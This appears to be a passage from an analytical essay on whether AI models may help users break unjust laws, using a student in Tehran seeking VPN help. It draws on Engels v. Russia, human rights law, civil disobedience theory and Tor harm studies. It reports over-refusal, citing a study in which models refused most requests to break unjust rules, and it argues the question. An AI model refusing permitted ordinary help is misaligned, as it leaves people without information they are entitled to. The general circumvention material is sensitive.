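In *Case of Engels v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights considered a web page that explained how to get past internet filters, which is almost exactly what an assistant would tell the student. The page was on RosKomSvoboda, a site about online freedom and privacy that Grégory Engels, a Russian-born German politician, had founded with Russian activists in 2012. It listed and briefly described circumvention tools, including VPNs and Tor. It also mentioned online translation services, which can display a blocked page while translating it.

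In 2015 a prosecutor in southern Russia asked a court in Anapa to ban the page, because the tools could give people access to extremist material on an unrelated site. The only defendant was a local internet provider. Nobody told Engels about the case, although his contact details were on the website. On 13 April the court declared the page illegal and ordered the regulator, Roskomnadzor, to block the site immediately. Roskomnadzor told Engels it would block the whole site unless he deleted the page, so he deleted it. His lawyer appealed, pointing out that no Russian law prohibited information about such tools, but the regional court rejected the appeal without addressing that argument.

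Engels then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects free expression in terms similar to Article 19's. The Russian government argued that the page had given users unlimited access to banned extremist material. It added that nobody had violated Engels's rights, since the authorities had never blocked his site.

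On 23 June 2020 seven judges ruled unanimously for Engels. They held that the threat of a block had forced him to remove the page, and that this also interfered with readers' right to receive the information. The judges called the breadth of the Russian statute "exceptional and unparalleled". It let courts ban any material that "should be prohibited" without naming any categories, so no website owner could have known in advance what it covered.

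The judges also rejected the prosecutor's reasoning. The Anapa court had found no extremist content on the page and no law against the tools, only the possibility of somebody using them to read extremist content elsewhere. The judges wrote that a printing press can produce a school textbook or an extremist pamphlet, and that suppressing information about circumvention tools is like restricting printers and photocopiers because people can copy such pamphlets. They listed ordinary uses of the tools that the Russian court had ignored, such as secure connections to remote servers. They also found that Engels had no effective remedy in Russia and awarded him the full €10,000 he had claimed.

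The judgment supports an assistant that explains VPNs, because the page gave the public the same kind of information that the student is asking for. But it doesn't establish that a state may never ban such explanations. The judges decided that the restriction was not "prescribed by law", so they didn't rule on whether a clear ban would be necessary. Organisations that intervened in the case, including ARTICLE 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had argued that a state can never justify blocking information about VPNs, because the tools give access to lawful and unlawful content alike. Russia has since written more specific rules, including fines for advertising VPNs. A court would have to decide whether those rules are necessary, and the comparison with printers would still count against them.

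The European Court of Human Rights decided three other Russian blocking cases on the same day as this judgment (Voorhoof, 2020). In one of them, *Case of Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020), the authorities had blocked an entire website over one prohibited e-book. The owner deleted the e-book as soon as he learned of the Russian ruling, according to Inforrm's *Case law Strasbourg four Russian cases on internet blocking* (2020), but the Russian courts refused to lift the block. The European court found a violation there too, which strengthens the case against blocking a newspaper over one article.

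The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention that September. The court can still rule on what Russia did before then, but not on the advertising fines, which began in 2025. A fined blogger could complain to the UN Human Rights Committee under a separate protocol that the Soviet Union joined in 1991, but the Committee can't enforce its findings. Iran and China have not joined that protocol.

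### What the UN asks of companies

The Covenant binds states, so it doesn't directly govern what an American company's assistant does. The usual standard for companies is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not a treaty, but under them companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government meets its own obligations. Those rights include, at a minimum, the ones in the Covenant.

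Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23* reproduces the principle that companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights. If the two conflict, companies should "seek ways to honour the principles of internationally recognized human rights". The official commentary says they should do this as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate their efforts. The trade publication Reuters Events calls this only a partial answer, because a company sometimes cannot both obey the law and respect rights. Governments have added little guidance. Of the 19 countries whose national plans Global NAPs reviewed, most did not mention the principle. Norway's plan advises companies facing such conflicts to contact an embassy or the foreign ministry.

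An AI company may face no such conflict in the student's case, because Iran has no known offence of giving advice about VPNs. Russia is more difficult because of its advertising ban. An assistant could explain to Russian users how VPNs work without recommending a particular one, which would partly honour the right. But their VPNs often stop working, so they might most need to know which service still works. OpenAI's promise to tell users what type of information it has omitted because of local law is another partial measure.

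The Guiding Principles permit this help more clearly than they require it. They ask companies not to cause or contribute to human rights violations, and they treat other support for human rights as optional. A company's "activities" include omissions, so an activist might argue that refusing to help the student contributes to the violation. That is a strained reading, because Iran's filter blocks the newspaper whether or not an assistant helps her. The argument would be stronger against a company that removed VPN advice because Iran had demanded it, because that company would be helping to carry out the censorship.

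### Human rights in Anthropic's constitution

Two critiques from 2026 argue that Anthropic should have based Claude's constitution on human rights law. *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) points out that the January version never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Shany, a law professor who served on the UN Human Rights Committee from 2013 to 2020, acknowledges that some of Anthropic's values overlap with recognised rights, including access to information and political freedom. Other rights, such as freedom of religion and personal liberty, are not clearly part of the constitution.

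In *Examining Constitutional AI*, written for the Integrity Institute, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues object that words such as "ethical", "helpful" and "caring" can justify very different behaviour. They want Anthropic to commit explicitly to the Guiding Principles, which they expect would keep the company's conduct more consistent across countries and under political pressure. They also want users to have a way to seek redress.

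Anthropic doesn't rank access to information above the rule of law, and for a question about VPNs this matters more than the missing term. Claude may therefore treat the Iranian decree as a reason to refuse that the student's interest has to outweigh. Human rights law starts from the right and requires the state to justify any restriction. The UN Human Rights Committee warns against treating restriction as the norm and the right as the exception. Under a constitution that adopted this approach, Claude would give the decree no weight until somebody had shown that it passed the Article 19 test.

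To ensure that the student gets an answer, a company would have to train its model to apply the test to requests for help. Mentioning human rights, as OpenAI does in its red-line principles, wouldn't be enough.

### A standard that no company wrote

The human-rights principle has a clear advantage over the foreign-law principle, because the result doesn't depend on where the provider is based. A Chinese company that applied Article 19 would reach the same conclusion about the student in Tehran as an American one. A student in Ankara would have the same claim, however the US government viewed its alliance with Turkey. Users could also read the standard and argue that an assistant had misapplied it.

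It also gives a steadier answer on Germany's ban on hate speech, because an American election would not change the result. The Covenant requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The UN Human Rights Committee says even these prohibitions must pass the Article 19 test, so an assistant would still have to ask whether a particular block went too far.

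The same reasoning also supports refusing help in the control cases. A man who wants a VPN to get around his former wife's protective order would be evading a lawful and narrow restriction that protects her rights. The tax evader can't rely on the Covenant, which contains no general right to property. The Universal Declaration does protect people from losing property arbitrarily, but an ordinary tax is not arbitrary.

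States disagree, however, about how the standard applies. Russia told the European Court that its ban was clear, justified and necessary, and China maintains that each state may govern the internet within its own borders. The European Court gives governments some latitude in deciding what is necessary, while the UN Human Rights Committee does not. No court will decide most cases, so a company would have to apply the standard itself. It could do so with some confidence for a ban on a foreign newspaper, but with much less for a wartime block on a channel that mixes news with information about troop movements.

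### From a violated right to permission to help

Even a clear violation does not by itself entitle the student to ignore the law. The Covenant requires states to provide an effective remedy through courts or other authorities. It doesn't authorize individuals to disobey in the meantime, or outsiders to help them. A defender of the human-rights principle needs a further argument to justify both the disobedience and the help.

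The best argument is that a right to information is of little use to people who must wait for the censor's permission. Engels lost his page in April 2015 and won his case more than five years later, with a good lawyer and an international court. The student has no comparable court to turn to. Kaye seems to accept this reasoning when he writes that people are forced to rely on encryption and anonymity to exercise their rights. The argument is weaker in a country where a court could lift an unlawful block within a week.

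### Rights other than information

The same argument would apply to other freedoms that the Covenant protects with similar tests and that governments also violate. The table shows what the human-rights principle would permit if it applied to each of these freedoms, assuming the law in question fails the relevant test.

| Right in the Covenant | A law that may violate it | Help the principle would permit | Can a state suspend the right in an emergency? |
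| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information (Article 19) | A block on foreign newspapers | Explaining a VPN | Yes |
| Leaving any country (Article 12) | A travel ban on a government critic | Planning a secret border crossing | Yes |
| Religion (Article 18) | A ban on worship by converts | Arranging a secret service | No |
| Peaceful assembly (Article 21) | A ban on all protests | Organising an unauthorised march | Yes |
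| Association (Article 22) | A ban on independent trade unions | Setting up a secret union | Yes |

If anything, the convert has a stronger claim than the student, because a state may never suspend freedom of religion. But the models in *Blind Refusal* refused most requests to break unjust rules of many kinds, so current assistants would probably refuse to help many of these people. The same reasoning would cover people who escaped across closed borders in the past.

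The list grows if a company follows the Guiding Principles, which also cover economic and social rights. A homeless family might ask how to occupy an empty building and cite the right to adequate housing. Their claim is weaker than the student's, because states only have to fulfil that right gradually, within their resources. An ordinary law against trespass doesn't usually violate it, although an eviction that left the family with nowhere to go might.

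A company could reply that explaining a VPN is safer than planning a border crossing, which may involve smugglers, forged papers or armed guards. That is a sensible reason to treat the two requests differently, but it is based on harm rather than rights, and it would not explain a refusal to help the convert, who wants to pray with a few friends in a private flat. A company that justifies helping the student on human rights grounds therefore has to help the convert too, or find another reason to refuse him.

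## Unjust laws and authorities without the right to rule

Under the unjust-law principle, an assistant may help break a law that is seriously unjust or comes from an authority with no right to make it. The convert who wants to pray with friends in a private flat could argue, without citing a treaty, that a ban on his worship is unjust.

Philosophers have argued for centuries about when people may break the law, and most of their answers depend on what the law does or who made it. These answers go further than the human-rights principle, which can show that Iran has broken a promise but not that anyone may disobey its laws. The problem for an AI company is that somebody has to decide which laws are unjust and which lawmakers have no right to rule.

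### What makes a law unjust

In April 1963 police in Birmingham, Alabama, jailed Martin Luther King Jr. for leading a march against racial segregation. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, his reply to eight white clergymen who had criticised the protests, King (1963) explained that he could tell people to obey some laws and break others because some laws are just and some unjust. He agreed with St Augustine that an unjust law "is no law at all". He probably meant that such a law doesn't bind anyone's conscience, since he accepted that a court could send him to jail for breaking it.

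King's basic test is whether a law agrees with the moral law, or the law of God. That test rarely resolves disagreements between people of different faiths, and Iran's clerics would say that their filters pass it. But King added tests that don't depend on his religion. A law is unjust if a powerful group imposes it on others but doesn't follow it, or if the people it binds had no vote in making it. A law can also be fair as written but applied unjustly, as when Birmingham used its permit rule against his march.

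Iran's internet filtering is hard to defend either as a just law or as the act of a legitimate authority. Officials use "white SIM cards" to exempt themselves from the filters, and the council that issued the decree on VPNs is unelected.

Besides these tests, the principle needs a standard for what a law may do to people. If the officials gave up their white SIM cards, the filters would bind everyone equally, but the student still couldn't read her newspaper. The American philosopher John Rawls offered such a standard in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in the sections reprinted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. He treated violations of equal basic liberties, such as denying a group the vote or repressing its religion, as the clearest injustices, because people can see them in a country's rules and practices without studying their effects. He thought tax laws were usually a poor target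 for disobedience because reasonable people disagree about whether they are fair, but he made an exception for a tax clearly designed to attack a basic liberty.

By that standard, a general block on foreign news is clearly unjust, but a merchant who thinks his taxes are too high should seek to change them by voting, if his country holds fair elections.

### When the lawmaker has no right to rule

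The other half of the principle concerns the lawmaker. In *The Obligation to Obey*, Raz describes a view that many theorists came to share after the 1960s, that every citizen of a reasonably just state has a moral duty to obey its law, though stronger reasons can override it. A state that is far from just has no claim to this obedience. Candice Delmas (2018) reports in *A Duty to Resist* that most theorists therefore see no special problem with breaking the law in an illegitimate state. They disagree about which states are legitimate.

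Joseph Raz rejected the common view, arguing in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that there is no general duty to obey the law even in a good state, although people often have good reasons to do what a particular law requires. On his later account, an authority has a rightful claim on someone if she would act better by following its orders than by relying on her own judgement, so a state can have authority over her on some matters and not on others. An Iranian food inspector may well know better than the student which meat is safe to eat, but the Supreme Council of Cyberspace has no comparable claim to know which newspapers she should read, although it might have one when the information is an army's position in wartime.

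Raz also argued that people in a liberal state have no moral right to civil disobedience, because the law already protects their right to take part in politics. A particular act of disobedience may still be justified. In a state that violates this right, he argued, people may exercise it as if the law recognised it. Reading the foreign press is part of forming a political opinion, so this argument applies well to the student.

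A. John Simmons went further in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), where he found that none of the usual grounds for a duty to obey covers most citizens. Few people have consented to their government, and staying in a country isn't consent if leaving would mean giving up a job, a language and a family. A general duty to support just institutions doesn't explain why a Dane owes obedience to Denmark rather than to Sweden, which is just as fair. Simmons still thought people have moral duties that don't depend on a government's legitimacy, such as the duty not to murder.

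If Simmons is right, the student has no duty to obey the decree, but neither does a Dane have a duty to obey Danish law merely because it is the law. Who made the law would then no longer distinguish censorship in Iran from planning rules in Denmark. Breaking either would be wrong only if the act was wrong for some other reason.

Even on the common view, the principle as worded is too broad. If the Islamic Republic had no right to rule, an assistant could apparently help a burglar in Tehran, since the law against burglary would come from an authority with no right to make it. The natural fix is to limit the principle, so that illegitimacy removes only the duty to obey the lawmaker and the burglar's neighbours still have a claim against him. The table applies this narrower principle to five cases.

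| Law | Does the lawmaker have the right to make it? | Is the content seriously unjust? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran's decree on VPNs | Doubtful | Yes | May help |
| Iran's law against burglary | Doubtful | No | Refuses, because burglary wrongs the owner |
| An elected government's block on a foreign newspaper | Yes | Yes | May help |
| Germany's ban on hate speech | Yes | Disputed | Refuses if the company acts only on clear cases |
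| Germany's income tax | Yes | No | Refuses |

Iranians elect a president and a parliament, though an unelected body chooses who may stand. The company has to decide only whether an unelected council may control what people read, not whether the Islamic Republic as a whole is legitimate. A similar question arises for a user in Chengdu, because no competitive election chose China's State Council. The company can help a user in Moscow without relying on this argument, since using a VPN there breaks no law.

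### Why a hidden VPN is not civil disobedience

The student can't defend her VPN use as civil disobedience, a common defense of law-breaking that has a good reputation because of King and Gandhi. Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who engage in it give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which shows the majority that they are sincere and still respect the legal system. The student uses a VPN so that nobody will see what she reads. She hopes to avoid punishment and isn't addressing the majority or anyone else.

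Rawls's category of "conscientious evasion" comes closer. It covers people who secretly disobey an order on grounds of conscience, and his example was secretly breaking a fugitive slave law. The student might qualify if she thinks she has a duty to know what her government is doing, but not if she is only curious about the football results.

But an act can fall outside the definition and still be right. Rawls wrote only about a nearly just democracy, whose citizens accept the constitution but face a serious wrong. He thought that if any opposition to an unjust and corrupt system was justified, nonviolent opposition was. In his theory, the purpose of openness was to persuade a majority that could change the law. Iranians can't vote out the council, and a student who announced her plans might achieve nothing except losing her VPN or being questioned by the police.

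King's letter contains the same tension. He wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and accept the penalty. He also wrote that he would have helped Jews in Nazi Germany, although that was illegal. He probably could not have helped them openly for long.

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee defines civil disobedience more broadly. Her definition, which Delmas quotes in *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?* (2018), is a deliberate breach of law, based on steadfast personal commitment, that communicates condemnation of a law or policy to a suitable audience. It doesn't have to be public or nonviolent. This covers Edward Snowden, who secretly copied classified American files and then explained himself to the press. It still doesn't cover the student, because she has no message for anyone.

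Brownlee's idea of conscience also makes secrecy suspicious. *Expert Report for R. v. Breen* (Brownlee, 2023), a court report defending climate activists, describes conscientious people as willing to be seen and to bear the risks of their convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, which she wrote with Delmas, cites her earlier argument that an objector who tries to avoid detection gives others reason to doubt her sincerity. That is a reasonable test for a protester who can expect a fair trial and a modest fine. It is much less informative about someone in Tehran, where being seen could lead to arrest and any sensible person would hide, whatever her motives.

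### The defence of breaking a law in secret

Delmas argues that philosophers were wrong to treat civil disobedience as the only respectable kind. *A Duty to Resist* defends what she calls uncivil disobedience, principled acts that may be covert, evasive, anonymous, violent or deliberately offensive. She doesn't approve of all such acts, but thinks each should be judged separately.

She argues that the reasons philosophers give for obeying the law sometimes support breaking it. One such reason is a duty to support just institutions, which should also count against supporting unjust ones. She makes similar arguments from fairness, the duty to rescue people in danger and the ties between members of a political community. She concludes that citizens may even have an obligation to resist, though they can choose how to do so and don't have to be heroic.

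A 2018 review on Crooked Timber, a blog by academics, titled *a superb new book on the duty of resistance*, explains where the mistake may have come from. The usual theory turned the tactics of the American civil rights movement into moral rules, although the activists chose them partly because they worked. In other unjust societies, resistance often has to be covert to work.

This defence suits a dissident who sends reports abroad better than it suits most VPN users. Delmas requires a moral or political motive, and a teenager who wants to watch Instagram has neither. But the teenager may not need a defence. People have to justify breaking a law only if they have some duty to obey it, and they have very little duty to obey a decree that is unjust in content and comes from a body with no right to issue it. If the ban on Instagram is such a decree, she needs hardly more justification for opening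 the app than a teenager in Paris does.

Secret evasion can also have public effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when many people quietly refuse to comply, their combined refusal can resemble a protest. So many Iranians use VPNs that officials must know the filters are unpopular.

Without the requirement to act openly and accept punishment, however, an outsider can't easily tell a principled lawbreaker from a selfish one, because tax evaders hide too. Someone who defends covert evasion therefore has to rely mostly on how unjust the law is and much less on the character of the person breaking it.

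### From the user to the helper

People usually blame an accomplice, such as a getaway driver, for contributing to a wrong. If a student does nothing wrong by using a VPN to get past state censorship, then whoever explains it to her doesn't contribute to a wrong, and any objection to the help has to be about the helper. This argument requires that her act be permissible. If she only had an excuse, like someone who breaks a good law out of panic, her helper couldn't share it.

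Delmas reaches the same conclusion about activists who supply people under censorship with Tor and similar tools. In *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?*, she calls this "electronic humanitarianism" and compares it to other aid for people in dire need. She argues that such help isn't even presumptively wrong just because an authoritarian government forbids it, and that if it were, its benefits would clearly outweigh its harms. Her discussion is only a few paragraphs long, and most of her examples are activists who chose to support particular protest movements. A company whose AI assistant answers anyone who types a question is in a different position, which might make its help wrong for three reasons.

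#### Duties to a legal order

A helper may have duties that the user lacks. An engineer at an Iranian telecommunications company has signed a contract, and an official has sworn an oath. Delmas mentions a French farmer accused of helping undocumented migrants cross from Italy. He lived under the law he allegedly broke and could vote for the people who made it, so on the common view he had a duty to obey it and needed a reason strong enough to override that duty.

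An American company has no such relation to Iran's council. It doesn't live under Iranian law or take part in Iranian politics, and US law authorises this kind of help. If it opened an office in Tehran and signed commitments to get a licence, it would take on some duties, but hardly a duty to help carry out an injustice.

Iran's government could also object that an American company's advice on VPNs is foreign interference. Rawls thought that fair representatives of different peoples would agree that each people may settle its own affairs without foreign intervention. But that right belongs to the Iranian people, who did not choose the council, and the student is one of them. She asked for the help, and giving it doesn't impose a government on anybody.

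#### Ignorance of the facts

A friend of the student knows where she lives and what she reads, but the company has only a few lines of text, which may be false.

Whether the user's story is true matters less than it first appears, because the justice of a national law doesn't depend on it. The decree and the record of what the filters block are both public. If the student is lying about living in Iran, she is probably somewhere that allows VPNs. A man who wants to get around a protective order could pose as her, but he would learn nothing he couldn't learn by asking how VPNs work.

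An assistant has good reason to be more careful about personal grievances than about published national laws, because it can't check the facts. Suppose a tenant writes that his landlord changed the rules after he signed the lease, and asks how to get round them. The assistant has only the tenant's account, and the landlord can't reply. For both grievances and laws, how careful the assistant should be depends on what would happen if the user's story were untrue.

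#### One policy for millions of people

Unlike the friend, who decides about one person, a company that trains a model decides for everyone who will ask it. Rawls saw a similar problem with protest. If many groups with equally good grounds for disobedience all acted at once, respect for the law might break down, so he thought they should coordinate and hold back somewhat. But he was trying to protect a just constitution, and Iran's filters aren't part of one. Tens of millions of people also use VPNs already, so advice from assistants would add little to the disobedience.

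The worry is more serious in a country with mostly fair laws. An assistant that showed millions of Germans how to avoid any rule they disliked could damage institutions that deserve support. This justifies a stricter standard in Germany than in Iran.

Refusing also has large effects. Pattison and colleagues point out that people used to share ways around bad rules on public forums, where others could find them later. If people ask models instead and the models refuse, that store of knowledge stops growing.

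Another problem is that every copy of a model makes the same mistake. Rawls expected order to come from many citizens who each thought carefully and reached their own conclusions, which would limit the effect of any one person's error. A model that urged all its users to defy a law, or refused to help any of them, would replace much of that separate judgement with its own. An assistant interferes less if it explains how VPNs work and what the risks are, then leaves the choice to the student. In this respect, giving practical help is safer than urging people to defy the law, although most people would probably consider practical help more serious.

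### Whether a company may judge a law

Many people will object that a company has no standing to decide which laws are just. Its managers are unelected, may know little about Iran, and have commercial reasons to call laws unjust mainly in countries where they have no customers. A model has even less standing, since it learned its views from text other people wrote and from training the company controls.

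Critics make a related charge against protesters in democracies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "epistemic arrogance." They say that someone who breaks a law the majority made is putting her own opinion above everyone else's. The charge fits the decree on VPNs much less well, because no majority made the decree and most Iranians seem to ignore it. The charge is much stronger against a company in California that overrules a parliament.

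One reply is that refusing is also a judgement. An assistant that won't help the student because of the decree treats the decree as a good enough reason to leave her without the newspaper. Rawls held that people remain responsible for what they do even when they accept an authority's orders.

This reply only partly succeeds. A company can refuse because it thinks it is a poor judge of Iranian affairs, without thinking that the decree is just. But OpenAI and Anthropic can't consistently claim to stay out of such matters. OpenAI forbids the use of its models for persecution regardless of local law, and Anthropic has written its own tests of legitimate power. Since they already make these judgements, they need a better reason not to judge the decree in the student's case. Their lack of standing is a reason to judge laws rarely and to rely on the findings of courts and human rights bodies where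 they can.

Some defenders of Iran's system would reject the company's standard altogether. The constitution gives the highest authority to a religious scholar, and a believer may think that ordinary people have no right to overrule him. Rawls conceded that his theory assumes a society of equals. He wrote that if a ruler governs by divine right, subjects may plead with him but not disobey. A company that applies the unjust-law principle takes a side here and should admit it. The Islamic Republic hasn't consistently taken the opposite side, since it holds elections and is still bound by a treaty that protects the freedom to seek information.

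The other reply is to act only on obvious injustice. Rawls similarly limited civil disobedience to "substantial and clear" wrongs, mainly to give protesters a good chance of persuading the majority. A company would adopt the limit to avoid mistakes. If the company helps only where nearly every informed and impartial person would call the law unjust, it will seldom help anyone break a good law, and its managers' political opinions will matter less.

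Pattison and colleagues used a politically moderate person as the standard for their filter, and they acknowledge that such a limit leaves refusals in disputed cases unmeasured. A block on the whole foreign press would probably meet their standard, but a German rule on hate speech wouldn't. An assistant that observed the limit would therefore leave the dispute over the German rule to German voters and courts.

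### The cost of waiting until an injustice is obvious

The limit would have excluded many of the people later generations admire. An ethics textbook that reprints King's letter as *Letter from the Birmingham City Jail* introduces him as "one of the most hated people in the US at the time". The clergymen he was answering called the protests "unwise and untimely". Most people at the time knew that buses and lunch counters were segregated, but many didn't see this as an injustice that could justify breaking the law.

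Choosing a moderate person as the judge doesn't solve this. In his letter, King criticizes white moderates at length for telling Black Americans to be patient and for caring more about order than justice. He would have failed a test based on what moderate white people in Alabama found obvious in 1963.

Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* that unjust societies tend to produce beliefs that make the injustice look natural, necessary or deserved, so the people who benefit have trouble noticing it. The victims often notice it much sooner, but others may not see them as impartial. A model trained on such a society's books and newspapers would probably have absorbed the same beliefs.

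Many white Southerners were wrongly certain that federal orders to integrate their schools were unjust, and they resisted them. A company therefore can't judge whether a law or order is unjust by how strongly people oppose it, even when they are a local majority.

It could do better by looking for warning signs that don't depend on popular opinion. King's tests help because an outsider can often find out whether the lawmakers exempt themselves and whether the people affected could vote. Another warning sign is that people can't appeal to a fair court. These facts were available in Alabama in 1963, when public opinion was still a poor guide. But these signs wouldn't reveal an injustice that a real democracy imposes on everyone, or one whose victims can't vote anywhere, such as animals.

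A company could also vary how sure it must be that a law is unjust before its assistant helps people break it. Let *p* be the probability that the law is unjust, *b* the good that helping would do if it is, and *h* the harm if it isn't. Helping does more good than harm on average when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *h* / (*b* + *h*). If *h* is nine times *b*, the company should be more than 90% sure that the law is unjust. If *h* is a quarter of *b*, it should be more than 20% sure.

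On this reasoning, an assistant could explain a VPN even if people disagreed about whether the block was unjust, because a mistake would usually do little damage. It would need to be much surer before helping someone disable an alarm. But the calculation depends on the company's estimate of *p*. When nearly everyone accepts an injustice as normal, the company will probably set *p* close to zero, and its assistant will refuse even if helping would do hardly any harm.

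## Harm to others and danger to the person who asks

A company that would rather not judge Iran's laws could look only at the harm done by breaking them. Under the low-harm principle, an assistant may help with an illegal act if it does little or no harm to anyone other than the person who chooses it. The student in Tehran wants to read a newspaper, which harms nobody, so the company can help her without deciding whether the council had any right to issue the decree.

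The idea comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Mill was limiting what governments may punish, and he did not argue that people may break every law that goes beyond that limit. A company that uses his test to decide what its assistant may help with is therefore going further than Mill did.

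### The student's request and a forged prescription

An assistant that follows the principle has to consider whom the act would hurt, how badly, whether the harm is reversible, and how much its answer would add to information that is already freely available.

Iran's government says that VPN use does harm others. In August 2026 one of the country's vice-presidents said that, according to security officials' reports, VPNs make it easier for the enemy to infiltrate the country and spy on it, as Ahıshalı (2026) reports in *İran Cumhurbaşkanı Yardımcısı, ülkede VPN kullanımının casusluk faaliyetlerini kolaylaştırdığını söyledi*. A spy can use a VPN, but the harm then comes from what the spy sends, and the student only wants to read. If she asked how to send a foreign army photographs of air defences, the principle would not justify helping her. The vice-president also complained that unknown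 people earn about $64 million a year from selling VPNs. That money comes from their customers, who pay it because of the filters.

The assistant's answer would add little to what people in censored countries can already find. Chinese users can get past the firewall with cheap commercial proxy services, which they call "airports". *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,431 active airports and a survey of 1,667 people who regularly get past the firewall. In the survey, 55% used airports, and those who used nothing else paid a median of $2.80 a month. The researchers recruited through channels for people interested in circumvention, so other Chinese users may find it harder to get started, but people find airports through friends, Telegram channels and even Baidu, the main Chinese search engine.

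But an answer that adds nothing also does no good. An assistant helps the student most when it tells her something the advertisements leave out, such as which services to distrust.

Forging a prescription for a strong opioid differs from getting past censorship on every point, and the assistant should refuse to help with it. The forger deceives a pharmacist and misuses a doctor's name. If he sells the pills, a buyer may die of an overdose, which nobody can undo. Advice on making the forgery convincing would also help more than advice on VPNs does, since people who know how to do it rarely share it publicly.

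In a harder version, a user has run out of her usual asthma inhaler, can't reach her doctor and wants to forge a repeat prescription. She would be taking the medicine herself, in a dose that a doctor had already approved. If only the harm of this one act counts, the principle comes close to permitting the forgery. An assistant can avoid the problem by telling her that pharmacists in many countries may supply such medicines in an emergency, but the principle is weaker than it first appears if it depends on such alternatives.

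### Tor and serious crime

The tools that let the student read a newspaper also hide people who trade in drugs, stolen data and images of child abuse. People raise this objection more often against Tor than against VPNs because Tor also supports onion services, or hidden services, sites that have a secret location and can be reached only through Tor.

For *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately*, the best-known measurement of the problem, Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020) collected data from about 1% of Tor's entry nodes, the relays that users connect to first, between 31 December 2018 and 18 August 2019. They could estimate each user's country and whether the user was connecting to an onion service or the ordinary web, but they could not see the content. On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of users connected to onion services. The share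 was 7.8% in countries that Freedom House rates free, 6.7% in partly free countries and 4.8% in countries that are not free.

Of 1,000 Tor users in a country like Iran, about 48 would visit an onion service on a typical day, compared with 78 in a free country. People in free countries can read the news without Tor, so those who use it probably include a larger share with something to hide. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that unfree countries have fewer criminals. Lindner adds in a blog post, *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, that the countries with the most Tor users include Iran, Russia and China, and that the overwhelming majority of users in such repressive countries visit the ordinary web.

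The Tor Project objected that the researchers had treated all visits to onion services as illicit and all other traffic as innocent. It pointed out that Facebook and several large news organisations run onion services so that people can reach them safely. The study would count an Iranian's visit to Facebook's onion service as potentially harmful. Lindner accepts that some onion services are harmless and some ordinary sites are harmful, but thinks most onion traffic goes to content that is bad for society.

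Both sides have a point, because a visit to an onion service is only a proxy for harm. The measure misses anyone who uses Tor to commit fraud or harass people on ordinary websites. It also leaves out people in censored countries who connect through Tor's unlisted relays, so the 4.8% figure may be too high for those countries. Because the study averages over countries, a country with few users can count as much as one with many.

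Not every recorded visit to an onion service comes from an interested person. Nextgov's *The Dark Web Isn't All Dark* (2016) cites an earlier finding that more than 80% of visits to onion services went to child abuse sites, but notes that bots, police investigators or a cyberattack could have produced this traffic. In *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots*, Paju, Abdullah and Nurmi (2026) tried to separate people from machines by placing fake criminal forums behind neutral links and a puzzle designed to stop bots. Of 219,173 visits, under 8% got past the puzzle and about 3% led to an attempt to register or log in.

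Those log-in attempts are still disturbing, because they show real demand for child sexual abuse material. The links gave no hint of what each forum offered, so about the same number of people got past the puzzle for every theme. Once people could see the theme, they made 38% of all log-in attempts on the sites about child sexual abuse and only 3% on the sites about drugs. The figures don't measure what share of Tor users want such material, because one person could make several attempts and nearly all the forums had criminal themes.

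Estimates of how much of the darknet is criminal vary with the method. Avarikioti, Brunner and colleagues (2018), in *Structure and Content of the Visible Darknet*, found that about half of the content they could reach appeared lawful. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana Portillo and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Snorkeling in dark waters*, linked 74.4% of unique sites to cybercrime, but they had started their search with keywords from underground forums. They also found that about 82% of the pages were copies of others, which earlier counts had not allowed for.

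A low percentage of bad users doesn't settle the objection, since one person who buys abuse images may do more harm than hundreds of newspaper readers prevent. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* quotes a 2013 analysis that found such material on 206 of 1,171 onion services and concluded that support for developing them should stop. That is an argument against onion services, and the student doesn't need one to read a foreign newspaper on the ordinary web through Tor or a VPN.

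Refusing to explain Tor would also probably prevent little harm. Tor is free to download from its own public website, and someone determined to find abuse material is unlikely to give up because a chatbot declined to explain it. This argument works for a plain question about Tor, when the assistant has no reason to suspect the person asking. But a shopkeeper can't excuse selling a knife to a man who has announced a murder by saying that the shop next door sells knives too. Likewise, if a user asks how to find abuse images or hide a drug business, the assistant should refuse, even if the answer is already public.

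### What could happen to the student

The low-harm principle doesn't forbid an act because it endangers the person who chooses it. But the danger to the student is serious.

Iranian officials have identified and threatened individual VPN users. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026), a press release from May, describes text messages that the authorities sent to people they had identified through their online activity. Two of the messages said that the recipient's use of VPNs and proxies "is a crime" and that the authorities would block all the person's communication services. A third, from the police, threatened to cut off the recipient's line. All three mentioned referral to the judicial authorities. The messages are stronger evidence of action against ordinary VPN users than the German migration office had, though they are threats rather than prosecutions. Using a VPN is not a crime on the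 better reading of Iranian law, but the messages show that this may do little to help the person who asks.

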